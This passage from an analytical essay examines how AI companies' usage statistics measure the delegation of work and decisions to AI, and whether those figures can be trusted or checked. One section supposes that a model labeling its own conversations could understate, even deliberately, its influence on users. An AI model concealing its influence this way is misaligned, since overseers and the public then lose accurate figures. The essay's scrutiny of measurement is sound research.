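Anthropic's samples don't provide the weights either, because the company drew one million conversations from Claude.ai and one million records from the API, regardless of their true proportions. In November 2025, about 45% of the Claude.ai conversations and 75% of the API records counted as automation. The combined share would be 51% if the API accounted for 20% of all work with Claude, and 60% if it accounted for half. A shift from the first case to the second would raise the combined share by nine points, more than any change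 between reports in the Claude.ai series, even if both published percentages stayed the same.

Even this calculation wrongly treats a chat conversation and an API record as equal amounts of work. A job's weight in the API data depends on how many records the software splits it into, and the number of records per job rises as Claude Code grows. Coding's share of API traffic could therefore rise faster than the amount of coding people delegate.

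Anthropic published a split of this kind in June 2026, attributing about two-thirds of Claude Code's higher autonomy score to people delegating more of the same tasks. That split compares two products in one period. A similar split between two dates would show whether people were delegating more of each kind of work or moving to products where they delegate more, but it would require each product's share of the total on both dates.

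A change in who uses the product has the same effect as a change in the mix of products. In Anthropic's survey, 12% of respondents were women, and their automation share was 7.3 points lower than men's after accounting for occupation. If a user base with that gap went from 12% to 30% women, its automation share would fall by about 1.3 points even if no one changed their habits. Anthropic has also found that people in lower-income countries tend to use Claude in more automated ways, so growth there would raise the share.

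### What changed in June 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic switched to daily sampling, combined chats with Cowork sessions, and introduced a classifier for what each conversation produced. Each change improves the data, but together they make it hard to extend the old series.

Daily sampling removes the risk of choosing an unusual week. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A seven-day sample from mid-April would have made tax questions seem much more common than one taken a month later.

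Monthly totals also depend on the calendar. Personal use rises from about 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. April 2026 had eight weekend days and May had ten. If people had the same number of conversations every day, the different mix of weekdays and weekends would alone make personal use almost one percentage point higher in May. The automation share could also move slightly, because people interact with Claude differently for work and for leisure.

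Combining chat with Cowork probably matters more. If chat stayed at its February automation share of 44%, and Cowork supplied a tenth of the conversations with a share of 70%, the combined share would be 46.6%. That 2.6-point rise would come entirely from the new definition, yet it would be almost as large as the rise over the first thirteen months of the series.

The new classifier sorts conversations into more than 30 kinds of output, such as documents, explanations and apps. It identified an output in 93% of chat and Cowork conversations. These categories show what people take away more clearly than O*NET tasks do, but the data for them only starts in 2026. A later report could show whether people have Claude write more contracts than in spring 2026. It could make the same comparison with spring 2025 only if Anthropic ran the new classifier on old conversations it still held.

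Statistical offices face this problem whenever they redesign a survey, and they commonly run the old and new versions side by side for a while. Here, that would mean taking one more seven-day sample from Claude.ai alone, in April or May, and labeling it with the February classifiers. The difference between that sample's automation share and the new monthly share would measure the effect of the redesign, and later figures could be adjusted for it.

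OpenAI's data have a similar break. *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) reports that about one in five consumer ChatGPT messages is now a request for information, but the increase is smaller than in OpenAI's earlier data.

### Work that no published series covers

The companies state most of their exclusions openly. Many of these happen to remove the places where people probably delegate most.

Business accounts are the clearest case, because OpenAI publishes data on company use separately, as Enterprise Signals. When the furniture company buys business accounts for its staff, purchasing appears to shrink in the consumer figures, even if the manager now asks twice as many questions and follows more of the answers.

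Anthropic's API data also don't include the many businesses that buy access to Claude from cloud companies such as Amazon and Google. If the furniture company moved its automatic ordering system from Anthropic's API to Amazon's, the same model would still choose the sawmills, but the Economic Index would no longer count those decisions.

The logs also don't cover downloaded models, which suit hospitals, defense contractors and others with good reasons to keep documents on their own computers. Some of the most sensitive decisions may therefore be among the least visible, no matter how much usage data the large AI companies publish.

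The samples also have geographic gaps. EU law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they seriously affect a person, so the European companies missing from the Copilot sample of Counts and colleagues may well delegate differently from the companies in it. Microsoft's earlier study, *Working with AI*, used only US conversations with Bing Copilot, a free product, from January to September 2024.

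No company can see what its users do with a rival's product. According to *What Google's new AI study tells us* (Nordqvist, 2026), Google's ATLAS study draws on more than 150 countries and 140 languages. But someone who asks Gemini for recipes and has Claude Code build a payroll program will appear in Google's data to delegate very little. If that person later moves the programming to a Google agent, Google's figures will show growing delegation and Anthropic's will show a decline.

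Combining the companies' figures would solve some of this, but the figures have no common unit. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) compares how three of the companies sort conversations by type of work. Anthropic matches each conversation to a detailed O*NET task, while Microsoft and OpenAI match theirs to a broader O*NET work activity. Anthropic used Claude to do the sorting, Microsoft used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and OpenAI used GPT-5 mini. A combined delegated share would require a single definition of delegation and the volume of work in each product, which most companies treat as a commercial secret.

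### The AI Observatory

Researchers at Stanford, MIT and other institutions have tried to build a public alternative, the AI Observatory, by pooling conversations that people agreed to share in seven earlier collections. According to Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, it covers 24,521 conversations from 5,000 users with 52 models, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Anka Reuel of Stanford, who leads the project with Shayne Longpre, told Guo that there is no independent source to corroborate the companies' reports.

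The Observatory's main advantage is that it covers several companies' models with one set of categories. Outsiders can also reuse its method, as *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) did when it applied the project's code to other public conversations.

Its sample is too small and too old to check the trends discussed here. The conversations date from 2023 to 2025, before most of the growth in agents, and average about 470 per model. With 500 randomly chosen conversations and a true automation share of 45%, the estimate would typically fall between about 41% and 49%. A sample that size could not reliably detect the three-point rise on Claude.ai.

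Pooling collections also raises the problem of how to weight them, as with products. *Dataset Signatures* applied the Observatory's categories to three well-known public datasets. Requests for advice, guidance or recommendations appeared in 29.0% of conversations in WildChat and 28.9% in LMSYS-Chat-1M, which researchers gathered through a website for trying out and comparing models. The figure was 57.4% in ShareGPT, a set of ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share. An equal mixture of WildChat and ShareGPT would give 43%, and a mixture of nine parts WildChat to one part ShareGPT would give 32%, but neither figure is the right one for AI users in general.

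Datasets differ in much more than topic. A simple classifier that saw only the users' messages could tell ShareGPT from a set written by paid crowdworkers 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even for two overlapping versions of WildChat from different periods, it was right 63% of the time.

Filters are another source of distortion, in public and company data alike. The larger version of WildChat originally contained about 4.8 million conversations, but the public release has 3.2 million because its makers removed toxic ones. If a filter removes a fraction f of all conversations, the true delegated share is

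(1 − f) × d_kept + f × d_removed.

If a third of the data is removed and 45% of the rest is delegated, the true delegated share could be anywhere from 30% to 63%. The extremes are unlikely, but readers can't calculate the range unless the publisher discloses the fraction removed, f.

Companies' published categories may leave out similar material. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that recent company reports don't mention erotic or pornographic content. *Dataset Signatures* found adult or illicit content in 4.6% of the WildChat conversations it examined and 10.4% of those from LMSYS. Erotic fiction has little to do with how much work people delegate to AI, but its absence suggests that companies can leave an unflattering or awkward category out of their summaries without readers noticing.

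Other public collections have different weaknesses. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gathered 142,808 conversations for *SHARECHAT* by searching the Internet Archive for links that users had made public. Of these, 102,740 came from ChatGPT and only 946 from Claude. People also probably share impressive or funny conversations more often than routine ones, and are unlikely to share those containing confidential business information, such as suppliers' prices.

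WildChat isn't purely chat either. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, found many prompts built from identical templates for jobs such as translation. Some people had evidently connected their own software to the free chatbot to use it like an API. Hicke and Tomlinson avoided most of this traffic by keeping only conversations from before September 2024. A researcher who included later conversations could easily mistake a few people's scripts for a broad change in how the public uses chatbots.

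Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, an opt-in panel of 73,852 people in the United States, is the most promising of these collections for studying change. Its published figures cover 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026, about one a week for each adult in the data. With a panel, researchers can check whether the same people change their habits, which would remove much of the effect of newcomers changing the mix of users. But it covers only one company's chatbot, and people who volunteer their conversations may differ from those who don't. A language model assigns subjects by reading only the person's side of each conversation, which often won't show what ChatGPT recommended.

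### All work and all decisions

Even a complete record of how every AI product is used would measure delegated work only as a share of work done with AI. The gradual disempowerment argument is about the share of all work, and especially of all decisions, that is delegated to AI.

The missing step is a multiplication. If u is the share of workers who use AI, h the share of their working hours in which they use it, and D the share of that work they delegate, the delegated share of all work is roughly

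u × h × D.

Suppose 40% of workers use AI for 10% of their hours and delegate half of what they do with it. That amounts to 2% of all work. A year later, 50% of workers use AI for 20% of their hours and still delegate half. The delegated share of all work has risen to 5%, although D, the delegated share of AI use, is still 50%.

Usage logs mainly supply D. The other two numbers must come from surveys or from estimates of how many people use AI. The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* estimates from web traffic to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that the share of the population using chatbots grew from about 18% to 28% between January 2025 and January 2026, on average across the countries it studied. In Singapore it grew from 36% to 63%. If the new users each brought as much work as existing users and delegated the same share of it, delegation per inhabitant would have grown by more than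 half in a year when the automation share on Claude.ai rose by only a few points.

The new users probably brought less work at first, so this isn't an estimate of actual growth. The traffic figures also come from a single firm, SimilarWeb, whose panel may be biased, and they don't cover agents that run inside a company's software. Microsoft's *Measuring AI Diffusion* instead estimates the share of working-age people who use AI in 148 economies from the company's telemetry, adjusted for how many people have computers and phones. Both measures count people, so someone who asks for one recipe a month may count the same as someone who runs ten agents all day.

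Official business surveys count the firms that use AI. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a sample of businesses whether they use it, and Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, includes similar questions in its survey of firms' use of computers. These surveys cover companies that use any AI product, including downloaded models, and companies that use none, so they are the best available check on the coverage gaps in the logs. But a firm where one employee drafts newsletters with a chatbot gives the same "yes" as a firm that lets a model choose all its suppliers.

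Worker surveys come closer to measuring h, because researchers can ask people how often they use AI and for what. One nationally representative US survey has covered generative AI at work and at home every quarter since August 2024. But people's memories are imperfect, and some workers may not know that a tool they use contains a language model. The purchasing manager, for example, would have no reason to report the software that orders timber overnight.

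Managers have the most authority to hand over decisions, but they are hard to identify in statistics based on tasks, so it helps to ask people directly. In Anthropic's survey, managers made up 23% of respondents, but tasks from management occupations accounted for only 4% of sessions. Anthropic takes this to mean that managers use Claude for other things. If a manager asked Claude to analyze a spreadsheet and closed a workshop because of the answer, the session would be recorded as data analysis.

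Company reports provide another denominator. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026), which is unrelated to the AI Observatory, used a language model to search 9,821 annual reports from UK-listed companies. The share that mentioned the company's own use of AI rose from 13.8% in 2020 to 45.2% in 2025. When checked against 474 passages labeled by a person, the model found 97% of the real mentions of adoption, but only 57% of the passages it flagged were real mentions, so the percentages are probably too high. The rise also reflects boards becoming keener to talk about AI as well as to use it.

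Jaworski and Sutton also used the model to flag when a company described AI systems that carry out tasks without continuous human oversight. They didn't analyze the results because they had not validated the labels for such rare cases. If the labels proved accurate, they would provide a useful series, though companies are unlikely to mention in their annual reports small changes in oversight, such as a purchasing manager no longer reading the offers.

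Governments have few other ways to see this. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) argues that they know little about how different sectors deploy AI, so they struggle to notice when a sector comes to rely on it too much. Economic Innovation Group's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) reviews the available data and stresses that even the narrower question of AI's economic effects is hard to answer.

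Nobody counts all the decisions in an economy, and it isn't clear what such a count would include, but many organizations count particular kinds. The furniture company knows how many timber orders it placed last year, an insurer how many claims it settled, and a housing office how many applications it decided. If the furniture company placed 400 orders, it could record how many had a supplier chosen by a model, and in how many of those an employee considered another offer first. A business survey could ask for the same two numbers. The answers would show whether the number of orders where a model chose the supplier had risen from 40 to 300, regardless of which company's model was used or how many conversations it took.

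## Whether companies can be relied on to measure themselves

Until business surveys ask who chose the supplier, most evidence on delegation will come from the AI companies themselves. The case for relying on their figures has five premises:

1. If people hand more decisions to AI, the companies' logs contain the change.
2. The companies' categories separate it from other changes in how people use AI.
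3. The companies keep their methods stable long enough to show a trend.
4. They publish the result even if it is unwelcome.
5. Outsiders can check it.

If all five premises are true, a gradual shift of decisions would appear in the published statistics, and people would have good reason to believe it. But the argument depends on every premise, and five independent claims that are each 80% likely have only a 33% chance of all being true.

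The first three are true only in part. Logs contain the AI's recommendation but usually not the order that followed. Privacy rules also limited Sharma and colleagues to analyzing single transcripts, so they couldn't have seen the purchasing manager at the furniture company move over two years from asking for tables to accepting recommendations. In the regular series, only Anthropic's autonomy score is about who decides. Anthropic changed its classifier in 2025 and its sampling in 2026. OpenAI has used the same prompts throughout Signals, but its Asking label covers both requests for facts and requests to be told what to do.

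Even a perfectly honest company could have all of these problems. Its interests matter much more to whether it publishes bad news and whether anyone can check its figures.

### Heavy use and human control

An AI company gains from showing that people use its products heavily. *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic filed the document that US companies submit before selling shares to the public, and that it is racing OpenAI to go public. Investors will want to see growth, and customers who hand over large jobs use more tokens than customers who ask for recipes.

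The same company gains from showing that people stay in charge. A customer's lawyers will be happier with an assistant than with a machine that makes the decisions, and governments will have less reason to regulate an assistant. OpenAI published its first Signals report in February 2026 under the heading "Global affairs". In it, OpenAI tells policymakers that if AI mostly augments workers rather than replacing them, the focus shifts to productivity, mobility and the quality of work. This inference is reasonable, but it also serves OpenAI's interests.

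A finding that people delegate a great deal of work and supervise it well serves both interests, so the two don't cancel out. Johnston and colleagues describe the most intensive Codex users inside OpenAI in much this way, as people who delegate, monitor, review and coordinate. But their measures of intensive use quantify the delegation and not how much of the agents' work these users review.

### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

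Tom Cunningham was a lead author of *How People Use ChatGPT*, the study behind OpenAI's usage statistics. According to press reports and his METR staff biography, *Tom Cunningham*, he left OpenAI in September 2025, the month the study came out, and now works at METR, an AI evaluation group.

In December 2025 Wired reported why Cunningham had left OpenAI's economic research team, and eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) summarizes the report. In a farewell message to colleagues, he described a tension between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI. At least one other member of the team had left in recent months. Unnamed sources told Wired that the company had become more cautious about publishing work on economic harms such as job losses. They thought it preferred positive findings, such as an estimate that AI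 saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* cites a Wired report that Aaron Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist and the first author of the ChatGPT study, answers to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer. Gizmodo describes Lehane as an expert on damage control.

OpenAI denied suppressing research. Its spokesperson Rob Friedlander told Wired that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji, and that the team studies disruption as well as benefits. Chief strategy officer Jason Kwon had replied to the concerns in an internal message that Wired saw, writing that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects, but that as the leading company in AI it is also "expected to take agency for the outcomes".

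The evidence is limited. Much of it comes from anonymous sources, and neither eWeek nor Gizmodo names a particular study that OpenAI blocked. The reported disagreement was also about jobs rather than who makes decisions. But OpenAI's reply doesn't really contradict the complaint, since a team can publish more papers while avoiding a subject. Kwon's message could reasonably mean that a company should have a plan for a problem before publicizing it. But when a change is slow and gets harder to reverse, waiting even a year for a plan would be harmful.

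*Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* (October 2024) is Miles Brundage's first-hand account of OpenAI's publication review. Brundage had led the company's policy research and helped write several versions of its publication rules. He thought some constraints were reasonable in industry, but that OpenAI's had "become too much" for him. He was also sure that his own analysis had contained some bias, although he had tried to be impartial about the people he worked with every day. If he was right, a company's research can lean in its favor even when nobody is censored.

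Anthropic instead puts its economics and societal impacts teams in the Anthropic Institute, which it set up to tell the public what it learns while building AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, leads the institute under the new title of Head of Public Benefit. The institute seems more likely to publish unwelcome findings than a global affairs department would be, but it is still part of the company, and Clark presumably has a large financial stake in Anthropic.

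### What the Codex paper discloses

*The Shift to Agentic AI*, the June 2026 study of Codex by Johnston and colleagues, lists three universities beside OpenAI on its first page, but these affiliations do not establish that the study was independent. The same page discloses that David Holtz of Columbia and Prasanna Tambe of the University of Pennsylvania contributed as paid contractors for OpenAI. The third university, Duke, is Chatterji's affiliation.

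Four people reviewed the paper, including Sarah Friar, whom OpenAI had hired as chief financial officer (Fortune, 2024). Four others gave editorial feedback, including Rob Friedlander, the spokesperson who had answered Wired's questions about suppressed research six months earlier.

None of this means the figures are wrong. A contract may be the way OpenAI lets an outsider work with confidential data, and a chief financial officer might read a draft only to make sure it reveals no financial secrets. Readers can't tell from the acknowledgments what the reviewers looked for or whether they asked for changes. OpenAI deserves credit for the disclosure, since without it nobody outside the company could raise the question.

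Academic co-authors offer some protection, because they have reputations to lose and can take their names off a paper they think is false. But they protect readers much better against wrong numbers than against missing ones. If a company decided not to publish a table showing that users rarely review their agents' work, the co-authors' reputations would not suffer, because no reader would know the table existed.

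### Unwelcome results that companies have published

The strongest argument for relying on the companies is that they have published unflattering results. In OpenAI's own data, work makes up a shrinking share of consumer ChatGPT messages, which a company selling to businesses would be unlikely to advertise. Wilmers and colleagues disclosed that Anthropic was hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff and that agents were writing more than many employees could read.

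The Anthropic findings are less unwelcome to the company than they seem. The same study found that employees produced more code per person, closed more sales per representative and processed more contracts. Even the findings that Anthropic needs fewer beginners and produces more than its staff can read are fairly good advertising to executives deciding whether to buy Claude.

*Who's in Charge?* is a better example. Sharma and colleagues reported that disempowerment potential had risen and that users rated such conversations favorably. They also noted that the rise coincided with the release of two new Claude models, though they couldn't tell whether the models caused it. These findings seem unlikely to help sell Claude. Two of the four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, came from outside Anthropic and had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*. They had no obvious reason to play the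 problem down, and might even have been inclined to look for it.

Publishing an alarming statistic is good evidence of a company's honesty only if the statistic is unwelcome to the company, and such statistics hurt some companies less than others. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has often warned that AI could automate much white-collar work. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused the company of using fear to get regulation that would favor it, eWeek reports. The accusation may be unfair, but an alarming statistic fits Anthropic's public position better than OpenAI's.

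If a company releases three unwelcome results, outsiders also can't tell whether it had only those three or thirty. Researchers told Guo that companies "only release the data they want us to see". Published reports can't prove or disprove this, even if companies release a few more.

Balayn and colleagues examined 111 industry documents. Several covered deliberate misuse, but none covered harm that ordinary users might do by accident. *Who's in Charge?* has since filled part of that gap. Of the 111 documents, 34% stated no method, and only 11 drew on large-scale analysis of logs. Balayn and colleagues think some of these choices may be strategic, but that privacy obligations and the cost of research could also explain them. Three of the five researchers work at Microsoft, whose documents were in the collection, so their paper is an example of company researchers publishing criticism of their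 own industry.

A company can also withhold a result by publishing nothing for a while. Anthropic has promised more detailed Economic Index data at a higher frequency, and wants to be "an early warning signal for significant change and disruption". It published three Index reports in the first half of 2026, but the Index page showed no further update by mid-November. The cause could be ordinary, such as the work of switching to continuous sampling, and Anthropic published other research in the meantime. But because it had announced no date for the next report, outsiders could not tell an ordinary delay from reluctance to publish. OpenAI has committed to updating Signals every quarter, which is better because readers would notice a missing quarter.

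### Why outsiders can't check the labels

Suppose OpenAI reports that 9% of messages last month asked ChatGPT to make a decision, and a researcher wants to check this. The researcher can get the classifier's prompt and the percentages from OpenAI, but can't independently check the labels without the messages, which the method is designed to keep people from reading.

A classifier that does well on WildChat may still mislabel ChatGPT's messages, even with the same prompt. The AI Observatory and similar collections are too small and too old for an independent comparison.

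Privacy protection also hides errors from the company itself, as Anthropic (2026) acknowledges. A bad label could therefore go unnoticed for years, even if no one at the company is trying to hide it.

The evidence may also disappear. Balayn and colleagues quote an Anthropic report on university students that used conversations from a single 18-day window because Anthropic kept chats for only that long. Deleting chats is good for users, but when a surprising percentage comes out a few months later, the company itself may no longer be able to relabel the conversations behind it.

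Outsiders can still catch some mistakes. They can check a headline claim against tables that cross one label with another, and such tables show that about 37% of Claude conversations involved consequential tasks, not "over half" as reported. The random noise that OpenAI adds to its Signals figures, as a form of differential privacy, does little to hinder these checks. But the checks test only whether the published numbers agree with each other and with the text. The tables could be perfectly consistent even if the classifier had mislabeled a third of the conversations.

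Companies can sometimes check labels without reading any messages. Johnston and colleagues had a classifier sort Codex users into developers, other knowledge workers and personal users, then compared the labels for a small sample of OpenAI employees with the job titles in the company's personnel records. The classifier labeled more than 90% of engineers as developers and more than 90% of sales staff as other knowledge workers. This is a sensible test because the personnel records are independent of the chats. But no company has a similar record of which decisions its employees made themselves. An outsider would also have to trust OpenAI's account of the comparison, since its personnel files are private.

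### When a model labels its own conversations

The model that labels the conversations is usually closely related to the one that took part in them. In the studies that *Where can AI be used?* compares, Claude labeled conversations with Claude, and OpenAI's models labeled conversations with ChatGPT and with Copilot, which was built on OpenAI's models.

Having Claude classify its own chats hardly matters for questions about topics, because it has no evident stake in whether a chat was about oak or tax. It matters more for questions about who made a decision, because Claude has to judge its own influence on the user. Developers train chatbots to be helpful assistants, and a model trained this way might tend to label a firm recommendation as assistance rather than as a decision made for the user.

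The available evidence doesn't suggest that Claude always rates its own conversations favorably. It rated many as unsuccessful, and in Sharma and colleagues' study it identified some in which Claude had confirmed people's delusions. But a model could report obvious failures and still miss subtle influence on users, particularly if they are pleased with the result.

A constant bias would do limited damage. If Claude always missed half of the delegated decisions, the published share would be too low, but it would still double when the true share doubled. A changing bias could hide the trend completely. For example, the true share might rise from 10% to 20% in a year while the company switches from a model that recognizes 90% of delegated decisions to one that recognizes 45%. If neither model wrongly counted other decisions as delegated, the company would report 9% in both years.

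This could happen without anyone intending it. A company might train a new model to sound less bossy, so that it writes "you might consider the second offer" where the old one wrote "take the second offer". Users might follow the softer advice more often. If the company also used the new model for labeling, it might well classify its own soft phrasing as leaving the choice to the user. The change that increased delegation would then also make it harder to detect. A model could also do this deliberately to conceal its influence.

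Keeping an old labeling model for a few years would help with this problem, as would having another developer's model label the same conversations. The company could run a downloadable model on its own servers, so no chats would have to leave them. If the two models disagreed a lot about who decided, readers would know not to trust either figure. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because developers train their models on much of the same text and in similar ways, so both models may make the same mistakes. People would still have to read a sample of conversations from users who had consented.

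### Falsified, selective and irrelevant figures

Suppose again that people let AI settle 10% of the decisions they discuss with it, and that this share rises to 20%. The public could fail to learn about the increase in three different ways.

The company could falsify the figure and report 10% both times. No source discussed here contains evidence that an AI company has done this with usage data. It would be risky because several employees would know, and some of them might join a rival or talk to a journalist. A company preparing to sell shares also has to worry about misleading investors. The remedy for falsification is an auditor who can rerun the analysis on the company's own records, with penalties if the results don't match.

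Publishing figures selectively is easier and safer than falsifying them, since every published number can be true. Suppose a company tracks eight measures of delegation, and each has an 80% chance of rising when delegation really does rise. If the measures were independent, there would be an 83% chance that at least one did not rise (1 − 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.83), and the company could put that one in its press release. Real measures tend to move together, so the true chance would be lower, but a company with many measures will often have a reassuring one. An auditor who checked only the published figure would find nothing wrong. A company can prevent this by committing in advance to a list of measures and a publication date, then publishing all of them whatever the results.

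Finally, the company could honestly measure the wrong thing. It could publish a correct automation share every quarter while the share of decisions that people hand over doubled without affecting that figure. Balayn and colleagues found a related problem in the Anthropic report on students. The report took a direct conversation as a sign that the student wanted an answer as quickly as possible, but a student may ask only one question for other reasons, so even a correct count can be misinterpreted. Audits and fixed publication dates can't solve this problem, and might make it worse by giving an irrelevant number more authority. The company would need to ask a better question and collect evidence about what people did after the conversation.

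Of the three, only honest measurement of the wrong thing is clearly happening already. The evidence that companies publish selectively consists of their motive to do so, the accounts of former employees and some gaps in the record. That is enough to justify precautions but not to conclude that OpenAI or anyone else has hidden a rise in delegation. Companies also have an innocent reason for measuring the wrong thing, since they began with questions about jobs and productivity. Anthropic concedes that the analyses AI labs publish often answer the lab's own questions rather than those of outside researchers.

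Companies can measure oversight when they decide to. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, reports how well people oversee the actions of AI agents on the company's own systems and how much of its AI research is done by AI. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor such figures. These measures cover decisions inside Anthropic, where the company controls both the agents and the approval steps. To measure oversight of a customer's decisions, such as the furniture company's timber orders, Anthropic would also need the customer's cooperation.

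## Independent access to usage data

How much outsiders can check depends on who writes the questions, who runs the analysis and who decides what to release. A company that publishes a transparency report does all three. It gives up a little control when it releases tables others can reanalyze, and more when it runs questions written by outside researchers or lets evaluators work inside the company. It has less control still over conversations users donate, and the least when a law entitles researchers to data it would rather not share.

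### Transparency reports and released tables

In 2023 two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, wrote in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the debate about AI's harms was happening in a "data vacuum". Nobody outside the companies knew how many people asked chatbots for a diagnosis or for legal advice, or how often the answers were wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted AI companies to publish regular reports, as social media companies do. For each kind of harmful output, the company would define the harm, explain how it is detected, state how often it occurs and assess how well the safeguards work.

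Their list of harms included overreliance on AI for medical, legal or financial advice, which is close to decision delegation. They thought companies could afford to measure it because a small sample of conversations would be enough. Software could pick out the medical conversations, and an expert would judge whether the chatbot's advice was wrong.

Companies have since done roughly half of this. Readers can now look up how common health or legal questions are, but the main published series don't show how often the answers were wrong. A doctor or lawyer would have to read conversations to find out, which privacy-preserving analysis is designed to avoid. *Who's in Charge?* came closer by estimating how often Claude might distort people's beliefs, but a model made those judgments too.

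Nicholas also recommended transparency reports in 2024, and suggested that companies ask outside experts what they need to know as well as publish the patterns they find themselves. An official who oversees public contracts might ask how often somebody uploads several bids and tells the AI to name a winner. One classifier could count these conversations, but it might not show why people had them. In Nicholas's example, questions about a disease may rise after news of bad medical advice because people are testing the chatbot.

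A transparency report by itself gives outsiders little to check. Nicholas warned that such reports can turn into marketing, and thought this had largely happened with Microsoft's, the only one published at the time under the governments' voluntary AI commitments.

Released tables are better, because outsiders can compare them with other figures. For example, Facebook gave academics data on how people viewed and shared web links, through a project called Social Science One. In 2021 Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found that the data didn't match a report Facebook had just published on its most widely viewed content. The New York Times reported that the researchers' data had left out about half of Facebook's US users, those whose political leanings the company couldn't infer from their activity. Facebook apologized and called the omission a technical error.

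An omission like this can badly distort a result. If the included half of users delegated 40% of their decisions and the missing half 20%, researchers would report 40% instead of 30%. Academics had worked with the Facebook data for more than a year before anyone noticed, and Giglietto found the error only because Facebook had published a second set of figures.

Researchers could make a similar comparison for Claude, because Anthropic's June 2026 data and the tables from Stanford's SALT Lab both cover Claude.ai chats from late April and early May. They could check whether a topic such as coding has a similar share in both, allowing for the Cowork sessions that only Anthropic's data include. This could reveal a sampling mistake like Facebook's, but it might miss a labeling mistake that affects both datasets equally, since Claude labeled the conversations in both.

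### Anthropic's pilot

Nicholas also recommended that AI companies pilot ways of sharing usage data directly with researchers, for instance by running queries for them. Anthropic tried this in 2026 and believes it was the first time outside researchers ran public independent studies on an AI company's own usage data.

The pilot began in February with three groups that Anthropic already knew and trusted. Each group wrote its own questions, and Anthropic's staff helped to phrase them so that Anthropic Insights could process them. The groups tested the questions on WildChat and had a final chance to revise them. After legal and privacy reviews, Anthropic ran the questions on real conversations. Its staff read every cluster description before giving the results to the researchers, who never saw the conversations themselves.

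| | SALT Lab, Stanford | Human Information Processing Lab, Oxford | METR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | How people and Claude work together | How people feel while using Claude | Time saved by coding agents |
| Sample, April–May 2026 | About 250,000 Claude.ai conversations | About 250,000 Claude.ai conversations | About 250,000 Claude Code conversations |
| Clusters altered or removed | 1.9% | 3.33% | 1.8% |
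| Share of conversations in those clusters | 4.28% | 3.85% | 2.96% |

The samples came only from personal accounts on the Free, Pro and Max plans. Anthropic left out API customers and the Team and Enterprise plans, so none of the groups could study a company whose software picks its suppliers.

The contracts let Anthropic review the work on four grounds: users' privacy, information that could help people break its usage rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. They also allowed the researchers to publish findings that were inconvenient for Anthropic. The groups had about 60 days to analyze their results and share drafts. According to the pilot's appendix, Anthropic asked for some corrections to how the drafts described its method, and the conclusions are the researchers' own.

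The altered or removed clusters described how people got around Claude's safeguards. Anthropic told the researchers which clusters it had changed and why. Losing them would matter little for a study of delegation. If 45% of the conversations in Stanford's remaining clusters had some feature, the share in the full set would be between 43% and 47%, whatever was in the missing clusters. The percentages in the table exclude the badly phrased Oxford question that Anthropic withdrew.

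This pilot produced Stanford's findings on how people use Claude for important work. In the Oxford team's early results, users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm and to push back when it refused or disagreed. Patterns of absorption, frustration and enjoyment also resembled those in a separate study of web browsing. These are correlations, so cheerful users may draw warmer replies rather than the other way round. Still, counting how often people give way when Claude disagrees with them would be a useful measure of deference, and the Oxford team's questions come fairly close to doing that.

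When Anthropic described the pilot in August, Oxford and METR were still writing up their results. Anthropic had paid for all the runs on Claude data and found the process resource-intensive and, by the standards of an AI lab, slow. It hopes to expand the program but hasn't decided how many studies, or what kinds, it can support at once. It has invited interested researchers to fill in a form. It also published the exact tables that the three groups received, so others can look for things the groups missed.

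### METR's study of time saved

METR turned to usage data because its usual method, controlled trials in which software developers did some tasks with AI and some without, was getting harder to use. METR (2026) reported in February that its newest trial gave an unreliable signal, mainly because more developers were declining to take part, as they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it struggled to time people who ran several agents at once.

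The refusals are themselves a small piece of evidence about delegation. Developers who won't work without AI for $50 an hour may still be able to do so, but their unwillingness would make it harder for their employers to take the work back from AI.

A week before it reported this problem, METR had published a first attempt at estimating time savings from transcripts, using 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven of its own technical staff. The time savings factor is the time an experienced engineer would have needed without AI, as estimated by a model, divided by the time the person spent. METR calculated the time spent by counting ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message. For example, a developer who sends messages at 9:02, 9:07 and 9:31 has used two windows, or 20 minutes. If the work would have taken two hours without AI, the factor is 6.

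The seven people's factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13. METR treats these as soft upper bounds on how much more productive AI made them, because people use agents for the tasks where agents help most and spend the rest of the day on other things. Someone who works four times as fast with AI for half of an eight-hour day and at normal speed for the other half does 20 hours' worth of work, an overall factor of 2.5.

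People also give agents work that they would otherwise have skipped. Without agents, one staff member would have skipped 3.5 of eight code submissions, which accounted for about 47% of the estimated time. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that much of what agents do may be new work rather than work people would otherwise have done.

METR chose a pilot period that included the release of a new Claude model. Its preliminary finding is that newer models save people considerably more time than older ones. METR also found that Claude's time estimates correlated with known completion times from an earlier study of developers. The August summary gave no figures for either result.

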